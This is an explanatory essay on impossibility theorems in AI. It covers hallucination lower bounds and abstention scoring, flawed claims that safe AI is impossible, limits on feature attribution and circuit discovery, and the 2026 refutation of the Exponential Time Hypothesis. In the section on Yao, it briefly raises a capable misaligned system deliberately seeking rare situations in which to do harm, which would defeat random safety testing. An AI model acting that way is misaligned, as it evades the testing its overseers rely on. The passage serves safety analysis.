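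### False answers and "I don't know"

In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a lower bound on how often language models make false statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to imitate that text should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. A fact that appears once could easily have been missing, so the share of such facts indicates how much the text leaves out. Other people's birthdays don't help the model guess a missing one, as with the random labels in the no-free-lunch theorems.

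Unlike the undecidability results, this one predicts an average error rate, and its premises are realistic for a model that has completed only its first stage of training. It doesn't apply to a model that looks facts up or declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never makes a false statement, but few people would find it useful.

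"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' continued guessing to the way evaluations are scored. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, guessing can only help. The paper proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer would lose three points and an abstention would still score zero. A model that is 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6.

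OpenAI's own figures show how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

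Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. By contrast, AA-Omniscience, which the company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, subtracts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for an abstention. Only three of the models in its first results scored above zero. The theorem may have encouraged such tests, but the idea is older. SimpleQA has recorded abstentions separately since 2024, and the SAT, a US college admissions test, penalized wrong answers until 2016. Tests of programming and mathematics still mostly report only the share of problems solved.

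### Two papers that claim too much

In 2025 Jasper Yao published two much broader claims. One, in *The Alignment Trap*, is that safe AI through machine learning is logically impossible. The argument begins with a supposed paradox: people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, but teaching a model to be safe requires examples that cover all the rules. This misdescribes machine learning, which is useful because models can generalize from incomplete examples. The same argument would imply that no spam filter can work. It does support the weaker conclusion that examples alone can't guarantee perfect safety.

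According to one of the paper's main theorems, safe networks have measure zero, which means they take up no volume in the space of possible networks, just as a line takes up no area on a page. In the proof, a network is safe if its safety margin is at least some threshold. The proof relies on the claim that an arbitrarily small change to the network can push any margin below the threshold, which is false when the margin starts above it. If the threshold is 1 and the margin is 5, a change small enough to lower the margin by 0.01 leaves it at 4.99, still above the threshold.

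The proof notes that the margin changes continuously, which implies the opposite of the theorem. Around any network with a margin above the threshold, there is a small region with positive volume in which every network is safe. The paper's experiment is also evidence against the theorem. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) met its safety standard, while random sampling from a set of measure zero should find none. Safe policies were rare in this sample, but hardly any random network can recognize a cat either, and developers don't choose networks at random.

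A related theorem counts possible functions, but a design's rarity among all possible designs doesn't make it hard to find. There are 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four bits, so if only one is safe, the safe share is tiny. Only one of those functions correctly reports whether two two-bit numbers are equal, yet an engineering student can build it in minutes.

The paper's result about verification is sounder. Given a logical formula, one can build a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. Checking that the policy is always safe therefore requires checking that the formula is always true. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can do this in every case. For inputs of m bits, the proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, which allow no unsafe inputs at all. Yao nevertheless claims that a tolerance of one failure in a billion is also out of reach for any sufficiently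 complex system.

Random testing can check that tolerance. Three billion tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, however long the inputs are. At 1,000 tests a second, this would take about five weeks. The method requires a reliable way to recognize a failure and tests that resemble the system's actual use. Yao's best reply is that a capable, misaligned system would search for rare situations in which it could do harm, so average failure rates would be misleading. That is a serious concern, but the theorem doesn't establish that such systems will behave this way.

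Yao also claims that training for capability generally works against safety. Some trade-offs do occur. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, got worse at several standard language tests. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that such evidence comes from one training recipe and one set of tests, and doesn't establish a fundamental limit.

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) starts from the theorem that large enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function. Because these functions include wildly unstable ones, Yao concludes that every useful network must be unstable almost everywhere. This confuses what a type of network can represent with what a particular network does. Some networks of this type approximate unstable functions, but a given useful network need not be one of them.

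To fill this gap, the paper cites a theorem by Hassler Whitney as showing that almost every smooth function is dense with singularities. But Whitney's 1955 theorem describes typical smooth maps from one plane to another. Their singularities are folds along curves and cusps at isolated points, so most of the plane has none.

For common networks, the paper counts a "catastrophe" wherever an input lies near the boundary between two regions where the network follows different linear formulas. Crossing such a boundary changes how fast the output varies, but the output doesn't jump. For example, a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs and copies positive ones has a boundary at zero, and moving its input from −0.01 to 0.01 changes its output by only 0.01.

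The paper's numbers also reveal an error. It calculates that a safe network can have a complexity of at most 0.000028, measured in neurons or parameters. A single neuron is over 35,000 times that limit, even if it gives the same output for every input and so is perfectly stable.

Adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that cause a model to make a serious mistake, are better evidence for Yao's concern. They are common, and nobody has eliminated them. But in 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter built an image classifier and showed, with high statistical confidence, that for 49% of test images its answer was right and no change below a certain size would alter it. This is far from complete safety, but it contradicts the claim that useful networks are unstable almost everywhere.

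### Whether every impossibility is a design rule

Guo (2026) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, that every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule. Guo counts an impossibility result as a "specification" only if it has a boundary that engineers can calculate in advance, a measured penalty for crossing it, and a rule for what to do instead. Guo names the theorems of Arrow, Rice, and Wolpert and Macready as earlier results with this structure.

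These impossibility theorems don't guide engineering practice well, because none of them provides a rule for what to do instead. Rice's theorem is compatible with both Astrée's false alarms and Coverity's missed bugs, Arrow's theorem is compatible with the different choices of HELM and MTEB, and the no-free-lunch theorems are compatible with any algorithm.

The result on private statistics fits Guo's description better because it quantifies how much privacy is lost when answers are accurate, but the rule for how much noise to add came later, from separate work. The description is therefore a useful goal for new theorems, though it does not summarize the existing ones well.

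Guo's main example is the number of reasoning steps a transformer can take before its accuracy collapses. Measurements on twelve architectures put this "horizon" at 19 to 31 steps. A fitted formula estimates it by multiplying 2.74 by the natural logarithm of the number of layers and by the square root of the natural logarithm of the network's width. For 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the estimate is 27 steps. Guo advises letting the model reason alone up to the horizon, checking its work up to twice the horizon, and handing longer problems to an external tool.

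This has all three parts, but the theorem establishes less of the boundary than the thesis's title suggests. It only limits how the horizon can grow with network size, and the factor of 2.74 comes from fitting a curve to the measurements. Guo also argues that, given an assumption about the tasks, no amount of training can move the limit much. In a test at twice the horizon, training on 5,000 solved examples recovered only 3.2 percentage points of accuracy. That is consistent with the theorem, but one model's failure to improve doesn't show that no training method would work.

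By late 2026, the strongest AI agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day and involve far more than 31 steps. They used tools throughout, as Guo recommends, but developers had given models tools long before this thesis because a calculator or a test suite is more reliable than a model working alone.

Another of Guo's rules, which could help people who train reward models, is to test whether the Bradley–Terry formula fits their data, because beyond a certain mismatch the number of comparisons they need jumps. The test would be easy in the example with three answers, where the fitted model predicted that 58% of raters would prefer B to A, but only 40% did.

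### What changed in the laboratories' own documents

OpenAI employees helped write the theorem about false statements, so OpenAI is a natural place to look for an effect. In its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, OpenAI already ranked giving no answer above giving a wrong one in May 2024, more than a year before the paper. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had published a related theorem in late 2023, so some influence is possible, but a company hardly needs a proof to prefer that its models admit ignorance. The effect on OpenAI's claims was clearer. When it announced the 2025 paper, the company stated that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but that false statements are avoidable, because models can abstain.

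In 2023 Anthropic tried an explicit way of combining preferences. It asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, favored those with support across groups with different opinions, and trained an experimental model on them. Anthropic presented this as a way to give the public a say in how AI behaves, not as a response to Arrow's theorem. In March 2024 it added a principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used to train Claude 3.

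## Impossibility results about explaining neural networks

A neural network's answers alone don't reveal how it reached them, so researchers have built tools that explain individual answers or trace the calculations behind them. Since 2022 they have proved limits on several of these tools. Some of the limits hold only if certain conjectures about computing time are true, and in October 2026 AI models refuted a related conjecture.

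### Scores that don't predict the effect of a change

A feature attribution method scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. In a loan model, the inputs might be an applicant's income and debts. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, compare the model's output for the applicant with its output on a baseline, such as the training data or an input of all zeros. People often consider these methods reliable because they are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

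Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods with these two properties can fail at a common question, which is what the model would do if one input changed a little. A model with a single input x is enough to show why. Completeness then fixes the score, because it must equal the output at x minus the output at the baseline. The table takes x = 1 and a baseline of 0:

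| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output at 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x² − x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| x − x² | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75x² − x | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.12 |

The first three models get the same score, although raising x slightly increases the output of x² − x, decreases that of x − x² and leaves the constant model's output unchanged. The score for 0.75x² − x is negative, which suggests that raising x would lower the output, but it would actually increase it. The score compares the outputs at x = 1 and x = 0, whereas the user wants to know what happens when x rises from 1 to 1.2.

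The general theorem applies to any two ways a model might behave near the applicant. If the type of model is flexible enough, it includes one model that behaves the first way and another that behaves the second way, and both get exactly the same score. Any rule for interpreting scores must therefore treat the two models alike. If a rule is guaranteed to recognize rising models at least 70% of the time, it can't be guaranteed to recognize falling ones more than 30% of the time. Someone who ignored the scores and guessed "rising" 70% of the time would do as well.

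The baseline must also include inputs outside the neighborhood in question, which it nearly always does. The theorem applies to neural networks because they are flexible enough, but it does not apply to linear models, whose scores are reliable.

This claim covers only the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that the networks people train are easier to explain. One is a calculation for models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve. The score at x = 1 has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models. This result requires a widely spread baseline that averages zero. With n = 2 and the baseline fixed at 0.9, the sign would be wrong only about 1% of the time, because 0.9 is close to 1.

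They also ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. To measure an input's actual effect, they made 20 copies of an example, moved that input up or down by as much as 10% of its range in each copy, and ran the network on all of them. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both at whether raising an input would raise the output and at whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods, such as measuring the slope of the output at the example, could do better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. The tabular results are more worrying, though, because each input in the image experiments was a single pixel, and few people need to know what one pixel does.

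Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then testing the model directly, much as they did to grade the methods. In the table above, one run at x = 1.2 answers the question. For a model with ten inputs, testing 20 values of each input, one at a time, requires 200 runs, which takes little computing time for most models. Testing every combination of those values would require more than 10 trillion runs, so users who care about combined changes still have to choose which ones to test.

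Their example of what can go wrong is a study of clinical trials in which researchers took near-zero SHAP values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of patient survival. The rules may well have had no effect, but near-zero SHAP values can't guarantee that.

### Advice for similar applicants

An explanation provides recourse if it points to a change that would get the person a better decision. It is robust if a small change in the person's data never causes a large change in the attribution scores. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no single attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust for every model, and gives counterexamples for several popular methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

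Suppose a bank's model approves loans of €10,000 or less because they are low-risk, approves loans of €20,000 or more because they require collateral, and rejects everything in between. Applicants are willing to change the amount by up to €5,000. For rejected applicants, the explanation's score should be negative, meaning "ask for less", if they requested less than €15,000, and positive, meaning "ask for more", if they requested more than €15,000. A robust method's score can't jump, so it must be zero at €15,000. An applicant there could get a loan by asking for either €5,000 less or €5,000 more, but the explanation recommends neither.

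The conflict disappears if applicants can change the amount by at most €4,000. Nobody between €14,000 and €16,000 can then get a loan, so the score can pass through zero there without misleading anyone. The conflict also disappears if the method may return several sets of scores instead of one, a workaround that Fokkema and colleagues suggest, just as a loan officer would mention both options.

### Rival circuits in one small network

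Other researchers look for circuits, parts of a network that carry out a particular task. A common test is to remove everything else and check whether the circuit still gives the network's answers, but more than one circuit can pass this test.

Consider a network that receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons between input and output. Neuron 1 detects a without b, neuron 2 detects b without a, neuron 3 detects both, and neuron 4 adds a and b. The network adds half of neurons 1, 2 and 4, subtracts neuron 3, and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.25. The last two columns give the total when only one pair of neurons remains:

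| a | b | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Only 1 and 2 | Only 3 and 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 compute "a alone or b alone", and neurons 3 and 4 compute "at least one, but not both". Each pair gives the correct output on all four inputs, so we can't use the test to choose between them. Removing only one pair won't switch the behavior off, because the other pair still works.

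In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in networks that had learned such tasks through training. The networks were small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. In one that had learned this same function, 85 circuits gave perfect answers, and each circuit had more than 500 possible interpretations on average. They also started from algorithms and looked for places in the network that might carry them out. Several algorithms fitted, and a single algorithm could fit in several places. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) had already called the possibility of several distinct circuit descriptions for one behavior perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

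An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out from its rivals. In the four-neuron network, a stricter test that requires a circuit to match the network's total as well as its answer is enough to single out the neurons. The total is 1 when exactly one input is 1, but each pair alone reaches only 0.5, so the circuit must include all four neurons. What each neuron means is still open to interpretation, since neuron 4 could be counting the 1s or detecting whether there are any. Méloux and colleagues suggested that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But someone who knew about only one pair in the four-neuron network would fail to switch the behavior off.

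### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a more demanding way to test an explanation. A researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate steps, such as "check whether the first two words match", and a map from the network's internal activity to the results of those steps. The researcher then replaces part of that activity with activity from another input. If the algorithm is a good explanation, the network's output should change as the algorithm predicts.

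The result depends on which maps the researcher allows. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. As long as the network's activity differs from one input to the next, such a map can work like a lookup table. It lists the algorithm's result for each pattern of activity, and for each replacement it picks a pattern that leads to the required output. The map itself then computes the algorithm's results, so we learn nothing about the network from the match. Sutter and colleagues even obtained perfect matches with language models that couldn't do the task because their parameters were still random.

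Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which compute each result as a weighted sum of the network's activity. They justify the restriction with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in this form. This added premise makes the test informative again, because a wrong algorithm can now fail it, but it doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In the four-neuron network, the intermediate results of both explanations are the values of single neurons, so even the simplest linear maps allow both.

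The premise might also be false for some networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found information encoded nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, but it describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that encoded information this way. The lack of examples in large models is only moderate evidence that they have no nonlinear encodings, since researchers who search with linear maps are unlikely to find them.

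### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Even when a question about circuits has a clear answer, finding it may take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied many such questions for standard layered networks. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output on a given input, so if P ≠ NP, no fast method can do this for every network.

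The proof turns a problem about friendships into a problem about circuits. Suppose someone wants to know whether a town has three people who are all friends with each other. They build a network with an input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each friendship, and an output neuron. A friendship neuron fires only if the neurons for both friends are present, and the output neuron fires only if at least three friendship neurons do. A working circuit therefore needs the input and output neurons, three friendship neurons, and the neurons for everyone in those friendships. Three friendships involve only three people when those people are all friends with each other, so a working circuit of eight neurons exists exactly when the town has such a trio. The same construction works for groups of any size, so a fast method for finding small circuits would also quickly find large groups of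 mutual friends.

Adolfi and colleagues showed that the search remains hard even when the network is shallow and the circuit is small, though this proof relies on a different conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. Consider the problem of finding k people who are all friends with each other in a group of n. Trying every set of k people takes about nᵏ steps. The conjecture implies that no method can keep the power of n fixed, say at n², while only a separate factor grows with k. The proof recasts this problem as a circuit search in a four-layer network, where the circuit's size depends only on k, so circuit search is just as hard.

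Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out fast methods that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one's size. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input can make even checking a proposed circuit hard. Trying every subset of neurons always works, but it is impractical even for a network of 300 neurons, which has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, a 91-digit number.

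Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is an easier problem that is still useful. Such a circuit reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, though other neurons in it may be unnecessary. Researchers can find one for a given input by lining up the neurons and removing them from one end. The full network works and an empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 20 tests, even with a million neurons.

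The hardness results are worst-case claims about networks built to encode a puzzle. Adolfi and colleagues reply that too little is known about real networks to assume they are easier cases, and they point to experiments in which existing tools disagreed or returned circuits that didn't behave like the network. Those failures are consistent with the theorems, but they could also come from poor tools or from a question with several right answers. When a network has many working circuits, it is easier to find one but harder to know which one matters.

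### A conjecture that turned out to be false

Many results in computer science rest on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied, where each condition can be met in any of three ways. P ≠ NP implies only that no method solves every case in polynomial time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), from 1999, is that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is a more precise claim about related problems with longer conditions.

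On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The new algorithm's running time has an exponent of roughly n · log log n/√(log n). The fraction log log n/√(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every constant c > 0. This also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on October 16, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Both companies' results have machine-checked proofs. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation.

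The refutation doesn't make 3-SAT easier in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store an input that large.

It did remove the support for many theorems, and circuit search shows which kind. ETH implied that the search for k mutual friends needs a power of n that grows in proportion to k. A group of ten corresponds to a circuit of 57 neurons in Adolfi and colleagues' construction, and in general the circuit's size grows roughly with the square of k. Before October 2026, one could therefore have argued that finding a circuit of s neurons takes a power of the network's size that grows at least like √s. That argument no longer works. The hardness results described above don't use ETH, so they survive:

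| Result | Assumption | Position since October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete and linear scores can't guarantee better than guessing | No conjecture | Stands |
| One attribution method can't always be robust and offer recourse | No conjecture | Stands |
| Unrestricted maps match any network to any algorithm | No conjecture | Stands |
| No fast method always finds the smallest circuit | P ≠ NP | Stands if P ≠ NP |
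| A shallow network and a small circuit don't make the search fast | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands if FPT ≠ W[1] |
| The search for k mutual friends needs a power of n proportional to k | ETH | Unsupported |

The claims people derived from ETH and SETH are now unsupported, but as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity, the failure of those hypotheses doesn't show that the claims are false. The new algorithm also doesn't help with some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The case for the conjecture that FPT ≠ W[1] is now slightly weaker, because ETH would have implied it, but nobody has refuted the conjecture.

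Some researchers changed their claims within weeks. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026), from November, gives an algorithm for finding a small set of variables that makes a logical formula easy to solve once their values are known. The paper argues that a much faster algorithm is unlikely to exist, because it would lead to a method for 3-SAT that beats even OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Before October, the argument could have relied on ETH instead. The paper also proves that a related problem is W[1]-hard, which needed no revision.

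### What interpretability researchers changed

The clearest responses to the theorems are in research papers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, which the hardness results don't rule out for particular networks. It cites Adolfi and colleagues, but the citation doesn't show that those results were the reason for the work.

At least one company's team has changed course, but it gave experimental reasons. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced that they would do less work on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can interpret. In their tests, the autoencoders had done worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful requests. That December the team described a wider move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and toward specific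 problems with measurable results. This is close to Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to settle the question before choosing a method, but the team's test results were reason enough to reach the same conclusion without a theorem.
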